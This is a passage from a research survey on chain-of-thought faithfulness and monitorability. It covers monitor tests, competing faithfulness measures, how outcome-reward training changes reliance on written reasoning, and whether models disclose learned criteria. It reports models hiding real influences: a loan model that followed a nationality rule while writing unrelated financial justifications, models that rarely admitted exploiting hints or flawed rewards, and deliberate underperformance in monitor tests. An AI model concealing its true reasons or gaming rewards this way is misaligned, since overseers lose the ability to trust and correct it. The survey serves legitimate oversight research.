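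*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three kinds of monitor test. The first changes the model's input and checks whether the monitor can detect the influence of that change. In the second, the monitor must identify the steps the model needed for a task. In the third, it must predict a property of the final response. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example of steps to identify, the series of lemmas used to prove a theorem.

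Tests that change the input need a correction, because some responses would have been the same without the change. Suppose a hint raises the share of responses with the hinted answer from 20% to 60%. At least two thirds of the hinted answers (40 of the 60 percentage points) are then due to the hint. If a monitor attributes half of the hinted answers to the hint, its corrected detection rate is 0.5 divided by two thirds, or 75%. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses this formula and caps the result at 100%.

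The correction works badly when the effect of the hint is mostly noise. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, examined a test of whether monitors could tell when a model was deliberately answering badly. Late in a reinforcement learning run at OpenAI, the model largely stopped responding to the prompts meant to make it answer badly. Scores seemed to fall because the monitor was penalized for not detecting behavior that was no longer there. To avoid this, the researchers use 60% of the samples to check that an effect is real and the other 40% to calculate the score.

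A high monitor score does not require complete faithfulness. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The chain leaves out part of the computation, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow it. They prefer monitorability to faithfulness for this reason, and because they consider faithfulness hard or impossible to measure. The drawback is that the score depends on the monitor as well as the chain, so a monitor that can supply more of the missing steps could raise it without any change in the model.

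### Predicting answers to changed questions

An explanation should also help a reader predict what the model would do in other cases. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test of this. The tester changes the question based on the factors the model called decisive, then checks whether the model's new answer is the one its explanation implies.

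Suppose a model rejects a loan application and explains that the applicant's income is below 30,000. A tester can check this explanation by raising the income to 40,000 and leaving everything else unchanged. If the model still rejects the application, the explanation was wrong or left something out. If it approves, the explanation has passed one test. A high score over many such changes means the stated reasons match the model's behaviour.

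Unlike cutting the chain, this test works for after-the-fact explanations, since it doesn't require the explanation to have affected the original answer. But an explanation can pass for the wrong reason. If every applicant in the test with a higher income also lives in a richer area, a model that uses the postcode will appear to use income. The questions can also be too easy. Anyone can predict that a good model will answer 3 + 5 correctly without reading its explanation of 2 + 5, so the tester needs to measure how much more accurate predictions are with the explanation than without it.

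### Judging and auditing the steps

The most direct method is to have a person or another language model read the chain of thought and judge whether it supports the answer. Rahman and colleagues measured "reasoning faithfulness" this way. People labelled the chains in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) by looking for gaps, contradictions and signs that the model had justified an answer after choosing it. They could still label a chain with factual mistakes as faithful if it seemed to represent the model's reasoning.

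A judge can detect a chain of thought that contradicts its own answer, but not one that convincingly justifies an answer the model reached another way. In one of Angdembay and colleagues' examples, Llama-3.1-8B got a problem wrong without a hint. Given a hint, it wrote a locally flawless derivation of the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. A reader could not have distinguished this from genuine reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg ruled out human ratings as a test of faithfulness because of this problem.

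When researchers know all the rules a model was taught, they can check every written step against those rules instead of relying on a judge's impression, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did for their artificial language. Researchers can then tell definitively whether each step is valid, even if nobody demonstrated it. But a valid derivation can still be unfaithful, because the model could have chosen its answer before writing the steps.

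Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, add a check on whether the model's behaviour follows the written structure. For each step, they identify a smallest set of earlier steps that would justify it, then measure how much the model's prediction of the step depends on that set and how much on other earlier steps. If earlier steps supply 10 bits of information about later ones, and 3 of those bits come from outside the justifying sets, the unfaithful share is 30%.

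This calculation takes the question as given, so it measures only dependence on earlier steps. If a model takes its answer directly from a hint in the question, neither share includes the hint's effect, and the score can look good even though the chain did not produce the answer.

### The same chain with different verdicts

An invented example shows how the tests can give different results for the same explanation. Two models get the question "A shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens and 4 loose pens. How many pens is that?" Both leave out the loose pens and answer 36. When a note in the prompt gives 40 as the answer, both write "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 + 4 = 40" and answer 40.

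The first model copied 40 from the note and would give the same answer with no chain at all. The note made the second model reread the question and notice the loose pens, but it still needed the written sum to reach 40. The tests would give these results:

| Test | Model that copied the note | Model that reread the question |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint | Fails | Fails |
| CIR | Near 0 | High |
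| SR | 1 | 1 |
| Audit of the steps | Passes | Passes |
| Change 12 to 10 but leave the note at 40 | Answers 40, fails | Answers 34, passes |

Only the tests that cut the chain of reasoning or change the question distinguish the two models. Both models count as unfaithful under the hint test and as sound under the tests that use only the text.

### How far the measures agree

Angdembay and colleagues compared several measures with the human labels in *FaithCoT-Bench*. They report a score called AUROC, the chance that a measure rates a randomly chosen unfaithful chain as less faithful than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means that the measure tends to rank chains the wrong way round. These are the results for 633 chains from two open models:

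| Measure | All chains | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Number of steps without support from the question or earlier steps | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Change in the answer's probability when one step is removed | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Labelling every chain with a wrong answer as unfaithful scored 0.70, better than any measure except the judge. This is partly because 69% of the chains that people labelled unfaithful ended in wrong answers. The annotators could probably see whether an answer was correct, which may have influenced their labels.

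Testing chains by removing steps gave the reverse of the human ranking. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so its chain looks unimportant. But if a model has instead built a justification around a given answer, it may not be able to recover that answer, so its chain looks essential. CIR deletes everything after the cut, so later steps cannot make up for a missing one, but it would still give a low score to a model that can solve the problem without writing out its steps.

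When a measure and the human labels disagree, it isn't obvious which is wrong. The annotators and the judge that agreed with them best could see only the text. Angdembay and colleagues got the same reversal on chains whose labels came from planted hints instead of people, with scores of 0.39 and 0.25 for the two models. But the chains they counted as genuine came from problems the model could solve without a hint, which makes low dependence on individual steps more likely.

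Measures meant to test the same requirement can also disagree. Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B, which acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the answers that hints had changed, with a DeepSeek model that did so in 54.3%. They expected the Qwen model to depend more on its chain. One measure of necessity, the answer's sensitivity to small changes in the model's internal representation of the chain, gave that result. Another, the change in answer probabilities when the model's access to the chain was blocked, ranked the models in the opposite order. This shows that the two measures are not interchangeable, but it is weak evidence about which is better, because the comparison covers only two models and uses hint mentions as the standard of faithfulness.

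Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to score well on one measure of faithfulness, then tested them on others. They used four of Lanham and colleagues' tests, which cut the chain of thought, add mistakes to it, reword it or replace it with dots. Training on one test improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. Training models to react to mistakes worsened the rewording score in 8 of 12 cases, possibly because a model scores well on the rewording test by keeping its answer when the chain changes, but on the other three by changing its answer.

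Some disagreement is random variation. Mohammad and colleagues tested six types of faithfulness detector and attributed more than 80% of the instability in the detectors' verdicts to the random seed rather than to changes in wording, subject or model. Averaging a detector's results over four seeds removed much of this instability, so a verdict on a single chain from a single run deserves little confidence.

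### Tests for reasoning past the taught rules

When a model goes past the rules it was taught, evaluators need to find out whether the new step is valid and whether the model's explanation of it matches what the model does. An audit can settle the first question if the full list of rules is available and the checker accepts valid combinations of them.

SR and monitor scores are less suitable because a capable reader may fill in what the model left out. If a model goes straight from A OR (B XOR B) to A, a second model that knows Boolean logic can supply the missing line, B XOR B = 0. The score stays high even though the chain omits that step. Planted hints do not help much either, because the tester has to know the influence in advance and cannot do so for a rule that the model found for itself.

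CIR can show whether the answer still depends on the written steps, but not what happens within a step. As macro steps replace several lines with one, the model does more of its work without writing it down, and cutting the text cannot test that work.

The best way to test a model's explanation of a new step is to change the question. Suppose the model explains its shortcut by saying that anything XOR itself is 0. A reader can then predict that the model will still use the shortcut if both Bs become C or (C AND D), but not if only one B changes. A model that had memorized the string "B XOR B" would fail the first two checks, and one that cancelled any pair of inputs joined by XOR would fail the last. On the original question, all of these models could give the same answer, chain of thought and explanation.

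## Does rewarding correct answers make the written reasoning matter?

Rewarding correct answers makes the written reasoning matter on some tasks but not on others. This seems to depend mainly on whether writing out the steps helps the model succeed. If a model can learn to answer without them, its accuracy can rise while its chain of thought gets vaguer and has less effect on the answer. A monitor may still learn more from the reasoning after training, because a model can disclose what influenced its answer without depending on the steps it writes.

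### Forty puzzle tasks

Yu and colleagues ran the broadest test. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can check, such as rotating a matrix, sorting words and solving small sudokus. They mostly chose tasks that the model could solve sometimes but not reliably. For each task, they ran GRPO on 20,000 examples with a reward for the final answer, and let the model write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

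Causal importance of reasoning (CIR), which measures how much the answer changes when the chain of reasoning is cut short, fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. Sufficiency of reasoning (SR), which measures whether a second model can recover the answer from the chain alone, fell on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, so cutting the chain short hardly changed the model's answer.

Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the other tasks. Larger gains in accuracy tended to come with larger gains in SR (a rank correlation of 0.57), but the correlation with CIR (0.17) was weak enough to be due to chance. The 50-point threshold probably doesn't apply beyond these puzzles. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, yet CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR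 from 0.23 to 0.42.

The text of the chains of thought changed too. On geometry problems, the model began to write out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines cross. On matrix puzzles, it became more accurate while its chain shrank to a general plan or a partial restatement of the question. In the most extreme case, by the end of Llama-3.2-3B's training on Futoshiki, a number puzzle, its chain of thought read "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

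Model size made some difference. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks. Qwen2.5-7B's SR generally rose, but its CIR stayed close to zero on some tasks, so a model can write clearer reasoning without depending on it.

Some of the low CIR scores could come from padding after the model had found its answer. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning increased repetition and checking after the correct answer had appeared in the chain. But padding can't explain the chains that shrank to a plan. Yu and colleagues also used a more direct check.

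### Training without any reasoning

The training was repeated with a prompt to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, models that wrote no reasoning scored an average of 5.3 percentage points higher than those that reasoned first. On the remaining tasks, the models that reasoned first scored 18 points higher. So the model could learn the low-scoring tasks just as well without a chain of thought, and wrote one only because the format required it.

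An outcome reward has little effect on the written reasoning when the model can do the task without it. The formula that Kong and colleagues used for combined rules shows why. Suppose half of a model's attempts contain useful written steps, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 58% of the time. Useful steps then appear in 50.8% of the successes, compared with 50% of all attempts, so training barely favours them. If the model needs the steps, the success rates might instead be 95% and 4%. Useful steps then appear in 96% of the successes, and training favours them strongly.

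This explains why CIR might not rise, but on many tasks it fell. One likely reason is that the model got better at answering directly. Suppose that before training, the model gives its final answer a probability of 0.2 at the start of the chain and 0.9 at the end. The first cut then contributes a divergence of about 0.40 to CIR. If training raises those probabilities to 0.85 and 0.95, the divergence falls to about 0.02, even if the chain is word for word the same.

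### A few worked examples beforehand

On some tasks the model would have benefited from writing out the steps but never learned to do so. Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks, mostly about logic or manipulating data, on which CIR and SR had ended near zero. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, which they had prompted to explain each solution as if to a student. They trained only on the reasoning, not on the final answers.

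| Worked examples before reinforcement learning | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets. On a matrix puzzle, the model now wrote down the matrix, reversed each row and cropped the result, giving the numbers at each step.

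Useful written steps therefore did help on these tasks, but reinforcement learning alone had not produced them. Rewards can't reinforce useful steps if none of the attempts contain them. Two examples are unlikely to have taught the model much about solving a puzzle, so the smallest sets probably helped by showing it how to set out its work. The results on all 40 tasks fit this account, since chains that started out important or sufficient tended to stay that way. The correlation between the starting and final values was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

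The larger sets are harder to interpret because their examples came from a stronger model and may have taught new methods as well as clearer writing. Clearer writing may therefore not account for all of the gain in accuracy.

### Tasks that need written steps

If this account is right, models should depend more on their reasoning when a task is hard to do without it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this with Gemma-2-9B. They took questions that the model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its chain, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer more often on the benchmarks the model found harder:

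| Benchmark | Model's usual accuracy | Continuations that followed the error to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The errors also differed, with altered numbers in GSM8K and false statements in the other benchmarks. But when Jia and Mu altered numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the continuations followed the error, about 16 times the rate on GSM8K.

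They found a weaker pattern in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which followed errors less often in general. They attribute this to self-checking that comes from reinforcement learning. The evidence for that is indirect, because DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned this model on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which had gone through reinforcement learning. A model that spots and corrects an error is still using its written reasoning, so following fewer errors does not necessarily mean ignoring it.

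Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used a task with no visible error to spot. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the model tracks them through a series of swaps, writing the full arrangement after each one. Suppose the boxes start as A B C D. Swapping boxes 1 and 2 gives B A C D, and then swapping boxes 2 and 3 gives B C A D. Xin replaced one of the written arrangements with another possible one. If D A C B replaces the arrangement after the first swap, a model that relies on what it wrote will swap boxes 2 and 3 of that arrangement and answer D C A B.

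Across 25 open models, reliance on the written steps rose with model size. In the Qwen3 family, the answer followed the altered arrangement 16–18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97–100% at 14 billion. Most of this increase reflects ability, since a model that can't carry out swaps can't follow an altered arrangement either. Reliance correlated with the accuracy of the written steps at 0.99. But among models that could do the task reasonably well, larger ones relied on the written steps more, even when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps were correct.

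The larger models needed the written steps to solve problems with four or more swaps. Without them, every capable model performed at chance, averaging 4.1% compared with 4.2% for random guessing. On problems with two swaps, direct answers became more accurate with model size, rising from 9% to 58% in the post-trained Qwen3 models. As models get better at these short problems, they presumably rely less on the written steps, but Xin did not establish whether they do.

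Post-training made almost no difference. For Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters, the versions before and after post-training were within about two percentage points of each other on problems where their own steps had been correct. This is only weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because post-training also included other methods and Xin switched off the models' extended thinking mode. A sharper test would be to train one model with outcome rewards on two-swap problems and another on eight-swap problems, then compare their CIR. If the account above is right, CIR should fall or stay low in the model trained on two-swap problems and rise in the one trained on eight-swap problems.

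### Scoring the quality of images

Written steps may add little when a model judges whether a photograph is blurred or noisy. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which takes images as well as text. The model describes an image's quality and then scores it. In one training method, the reward depends on whether that score is close to the average human rating.

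To see what the score depended on, the researchers swapped the model's chain of thought with one it had written about a different image. They then compared the new scores with the human ratings of both images. These are the rank correlations on one set of artificially distorted images, where 1 means perfect agreement on the order:

| Model | With its own chain | Swapped chain: agreement with ratings of the image shown | Swapped chain: agreement with ratings of the other image |
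|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 7 billion parameters, after training | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 32 billion parameters, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| 32 billion parameters, after training | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Before training, both models scored the image that the chain described. After training, the smaller model mostly scored the image it was given, while the larger model's scores still depended more on the chain than on the image. With a second reward, based on ranking pairs of images correctly, the swap had almost no effect on the smaller model's scores.

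Training improved the reasoning chains. When the untrained 7-billion-parameter model used chains from its trained counterpart, its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.60 to 0.88. But the trained model did nearly as well with the untrained model's chains (0.88) as with its own (0.89), so at this size it no longer needed the better reasoning. The larger model's correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.66 when it had to use the untrained model's chains, so its own reasoning still contributed.

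Li and colleagues also replaced the chains with filler text or shuffled their words. This made little difference to the score of any model, trained or not. The untrained models would follow a chain about the wrong image, but they could do about as well without a useful one. A swap therefore tests whether a chain can sway the model, which is a weaker property than whether the model needs it.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found a similar contrast inside a text-only model. They took 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B from a training run on school maths problems and trained simple classifiers to tell early checkpoints from late ones by their internal activity. The classifiers had an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer token, where guessing would give 0.5, but did barely better than chance on the reasoning steps. Most of the detectable change in the model was therefore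 at its answer. But simple classifiers can miss complicated changes, and one small model may not be typical.

### When reasoning becomes easier to monitor

Other researchers have reported that reinforcement learning improves monitorability early in training, although monitorability is not part of the reward. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined how general this effect is. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which had both already learned to write long chains of thought. They rewarded correct answers and, to a small extent, format. The training data came from mathematics, programming, science, or instruction following, where a program checks whether a response meets the stated constraints.

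Most of the tests planted a hint towards a wrong answer and asked another language model whether the chain of thought revealed its influence. The scores are versions of g-mean squared, so higher means easier to monitor. These are the gains, averaged over the two models:

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
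| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column shows the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps, so random variation will have inflated it somewhat. The differences between kinds of data are more informative. Training Qwen3-4B on science reduced its monitorability slightly on science questions and much more on programming questions. Adding instruction-following data at the end helped most. The DeepSeek model peaked at 0.42 after training on the other three kinds of data, and at 0.57 after a further 600 steps of instruction following.

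Monitorability did not consistently rise or fall with capability. In the DeepSeek model, it rose with performance in mathematics but often fell as performance improved in other domains. In Qwen3-4B, it fell as performance improved in mathematics but rose with performance in programming. Training on instruction following alone made the DeepSeek model more monitorable but substantially reduced its overall performance.

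Xiong and colleagues examined the models' outputs and internal activity to find the source of the gains. Checkpoints whose next tokens were more predictable tended to be more monitorable, which suggests that training had narrowed the models' reasoning to fewer, easier-to-read patterns. They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In more monitorable checkpoints, both the reasoning and the answer gave more attention to the prompt, and the answer often gave less to the reasoning.

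The researchers conclude from this that the gains came mainly from narrower outputs and greater attention to the prompt, and that the model did not depend more on its reasoning. This makes sense for tests that plant a hint in the prompt, since a model that attends closely to the prompt has more opportunity to mention the hint. They warn that such a model could score well on monitorability even if its reasoning only justified an answer it had reached another way.

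The evidence for this claim is correlational, and another of their tests complicates it. They changed the conclusion of a written draft and checked whether the final answer changed with it. In Qwen3-4B, the more monitorable checkpoints also tended to follow the altered draft more. In the DeepSeek model, this pattern held in mathematics but less consistently elsewhere. So some of the gain in monitorability may have come with greater reliance on the reasoning after all, at least in one model.

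### Two effects of difficulty

Monitorability was lower on harder tests. It fell as logic puzzles got larger, and it was lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on easier science questions. This need not contradict Jia and Mu's seemingly opposite finding, because the two studies measured different things. Jia and Mu tested whether errors in the reasoning carried through to the answer, on problems the model could solve. Xiong and colleagues tested whether the reasoning disclosed a hint. When a question is beyond a model's ability, writing more won't produce the answer, and the hint may be the best source available. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model then uses the hint without clearly saying so.

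The difficulty of the training problems mattered as well. The researchers trained the DeepSeek model for 400 steps on mathematics problems, grouped by how many of 16 attempts had succeeded beforehand:

| Training problems | Monitorability on mathematics | Average over four areas |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (8 to 16 successes) | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Mixed | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Hard (1 to 8 successes) | 0.06 | 0.21 |

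They attribute the poor result on hard problems to there being too few successes for training to reinforce. Those successes may also have been poorly reasoned. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined correct responses and found worse reasoning on problems that the model had rarely solved at the start. In one example, the analysis began well and then made serious mistakes while working through the cases, but the answer was right. An outcome reward reinforces such a response in full. On the problems that the model failed to learn, its reasoning did not improve during training.

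### Rewards for shorter reasoning

Long chains of thought are slow and expensive, so developers often reward models for keeping them short. This could remove steps that a reader needs, or just the repetition that outcome rewards encourage. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three ways of doing it on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters:

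- ThinkPrune cuts off every attempt at a fixed length, so only attempts that would have run over the limit lose reward.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalizes the model for missing it in either direction.
- A group length penalty gives correct attempts more reward if they are shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

The researchers measured faithfulness by asking other language models to predict the trained model's answer to a related question, with and without seeing its chain of thought. If the predictions are right 70% of the time without it and 79% with it, accuracy has risen by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, which gives a score of 30%. The questions came from seven datasets, most of which describe a person and ask for a prediction, such as whether a patient has diabetes.

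This score fell clearly in 11 of 15 settings. The main cause was usually inconsistency rather than the missing text. The models had started giving different answers to the same question more often, and a random choice can't be predicted from any explanation. Changes in faithfulness correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) but only weakly with the length of the chain (0.46).

On the diabetes questions, before L1 training, Olmo3-7B-Think answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the rest, and its reasoning gave glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a medium length target, it answered yes 91% of the time when glucose was in the diabetic range, about half the time when it was prediabetic and a quarter of the time when it was normal. Its reasoning still gave glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer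 followed glucose reliably. The faithfulness score on this dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

Shorter reasoning was sometimes just as faithful. The group length penalty cut Qwen3-8B's chains by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%. ThinkPrune cut the same model's chains by 42% without reducing the score. Xiong and colleagues found that a tight limit could help. The DeepSeek model's average monitorability was 0.36 when they trained it with a limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 0.29 for a limit of 8,192.

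In tests by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, the training mostly preserved monitorability. When models adjusted their answers to suit a user's views, this was about as easy to detect from their chains as before, even when the chains were 70% shorter. Misleading cues in medical questions, such as a statement that most colleagues favour a certain diagnosis, were harder to detect after heavy compression. With the tightest length target, monitorability on these questions fell by more than 0.2 in all three models.

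The models' explanations obscured the cue's role in different ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue, and the monitor classified the model as ignoring it in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument, which made the argument look like the reason for the answer. The share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%.

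A length reward penalizes sentences that do not help the model get the answer right, whereas an outcome reward neither favours nor penalizes them. An admission that a colleague's opinion decided the answer is one such sentence.

### Reasoning that leads other models to the same answer

Training one model with reinforcement learning can also change how other models respond to its chain of thought. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) used GRPO to train two small models on medical calculations. They removed any stated answers from the models' chains, gave the chains to five other models and recorded how often those five agreed with one another.

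| Model that wrote the reasoning | Its own accuracy | Agreement among the five readers | Average accuracy of the five readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before training | 11% | 11% | 30% |
| The same model, after training | 18% | 39% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before training | 12% | 25% | 25% |
| The same model, after training | 45% | 46% | 44% |

Agreement among readers rose in both cases. With Llama, the readers also became more accurate. The DeepSeek model's chains led more readers to the same answers, but many of those answers were wrong, and the readers' accuracy did not improve.

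Pal and colleagues also asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate reasoning chains from four sources. The sources whose chains produced more agreement tended to get better ratings. With so few sources, this is only suggestive, but it points to a risk that training could make reasoning clearer and more persuasive to people and other models without making it more correct.

Agreement among readers, like SR, depends only on the text, so it can rise while the model that wrote the text relies on it less. For example, the 7-billion-parameter image-scoring model's scores stopped depending on its chains just as those chains became more useful to the untrained model.

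## Do models state the criteria that reinforcement learning taught them?

Models often leave out the criteria that reinforcement learning taught them, even when those criteria decide almost every answer. The clearest cases involve simple criteria that a model can apply without written reasoning. Other models, when asked directly, have given fairly accurate descriptions of behaviour they learned from examples. The two groups of results conflict less than they seem to, because both the training and the questions differed.

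### Loan decisions based on nationality

*Do models say what they learn?* (2025) tested an influence that came from the reward rather than from a hint planted in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct acted as a loan officer. Each application was for $5,000 and gave the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The prompt told the model to assess whether they were likely to repay, write out its reasoning, and then recommend approval or rejection.

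The reward counted "approve" as correct for every Canadian and "reject" for every American, but the prompt did not include this rule. Training used GRPO, with up to 2 points for the correct recommendation and up to 1 for the format and a valid answer. No points depended on the content of the reasoning.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applications, about 99.5% of its recommendations followed nationality, but it never gave nationality as a factor in its reasoning. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, up from 42.8% before training, and usually only in an opening summary of the application. A rule that favoured Americans produced essentially the same results.

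Instead, the model gave financial arguments that suited the decision. In one pair of applications, the applicant was a 65-year-old man with an income of $63,265 and expenses of $64,355, and only his nationality differed. When he was Canadian, the model called the shortfall a minor concern and the loan small compared with his income. When he was American, it cited a risk of financial strain and called the same loan a significant portion of his income.

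Either response looks reasonable by itself, so a reader would notice the problem only by comparing the two. The researchers point out that approval rates by nationality would easily reveal the rule, but only to someone who already knew to check nationality.

### Why training did not add the real reason

The researchers suggest that training could not reinforce an explanation based on nationality because the model never wrote one. This is the p = 0 case in Kong and colleagues' formula.

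They then tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income (income minus expenses). The model learned all of them except the rule to approve only applicants whose highest qualification was a high school degree. A second model judged whether each response used the relevant attribute to justify the recommendation. For most rules, responses did so fairly rarely, and training changed the rate only slightly. The main exception was the rule to approve applicants whose income exceeded their expenses, which is an ordinary reason to approve a loan.

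Training made the model cite the attribute slightly more often if responses that cited it before training had tended to be correct, and slightly less often if they had tended to be wrong.

Kong and colleagues' formula predicts this pattern and may explain why the changes were small. If 20% of attempts cite education, and 60% of those are correct compared with 45% of the others, then attempts that cite education make up 25% of the successes. Training therefore favours them a little. But once the model has learned the rule, it gets the answer right whatever it writes. Every attempt in a group then gets about the same reward, so GRPO has little to reinforce.

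A model could also cite the right attribute misleadingly. Under one rule, it had to approve applicants whose expenses exceeded their income and reject the rest. The model often discussed net income, so the judge counted it as having stated the criterion. But it treated a surplus of $90 as a reason for concern because it was so small, and called a deficit of $940 "not significant". A reader would learn that net income mattered, but not that the model preferred applicants with a deficit.

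### Did the recommendation depend on the reasoning?

The researchers took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality. They changed the nationality in the application, kept the reasoning fixed and had the model make a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. Nationality therefore seems to have affected the recommendations mostly by changing which argument the model wrote in its reasoning. A chain of thought like this could score well on causal importance without mentioning what shaped it.

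Readers who commented on the study questioned this interpretation. One noted that the reasoning seemed to end with a conclusion that nearly settles the recommendation, such as that the applicant is likely to repay. Another suggested that the model had already decided based on nationality and then used its text as a convenient record of the decision.

In a follow-up, the researchers let the model add to the fixed reasoning before answering, and the share of unchanged recommendations fell to 75%. When they deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model rewrite that half, about 37% stayed the same. So the model still responded to nationality when it could write a different argument.

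The researchers say the work is incomplete and below publication standard. They tested one chat model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from openly using nationality or gender. They also prompted it to assess repayment, which gave it another topic to write about. None of the rules required several steps of reasoning. But they think they probably overestimated faithfulness, because their judge accepted even weak uses of an attribute.

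### Hints and flawed rewards

Larger models have shown a similar gap. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When a planted hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For more worrying hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so the models were not omitting it to be brief.

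The researchers expected that training on difficult problems would help, because the model would have to rely more on its reasoning. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics and programming with outcome rewards. The rate at which it mentioned hints at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on the harder GPQA, but then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

Anthropic's last experiment was the most like the loan study, because it trained models by rewarding them for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in over half of the training environments they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a justification for the wrong answer instead. Anthropic notes that the tasks did not require a chain of thought, and that a model might be unable to leave out its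 real reasoning on harder tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes models more open about what influenced their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added a professor's opinion to the questions. When the opinion changed R1's answer, R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same pretrained model. They suggest that outcome rewards may encourage a model to discuss the opinion because doing so helps it decide how much weight the opinion deserves.

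They also suggest that training with reward models that score the whole response may have taught non-reasoning models not to mention such influences. When they had GPT-4o act as a reward model, it preferred responses that left out the hint. This evidence is indirect because they did not have the reward models that developers used.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between QwQ-32B, which was trained with RLVR, and its counterpart Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The method changes one detail of an application, then checks whether the decision changes and whether the reasoning cites that detail. On loan applications, it ruled out 97.0% of the candidate details for QwQ and 97.2% for Qwen2.5 because the reasoning cited them too often to count as hidden. It found the same number of hidden influences in both models.

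Nobody had deliberately trained these models to be biased, and the effects were much smaller than in the loan study. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the mention changed the decision.

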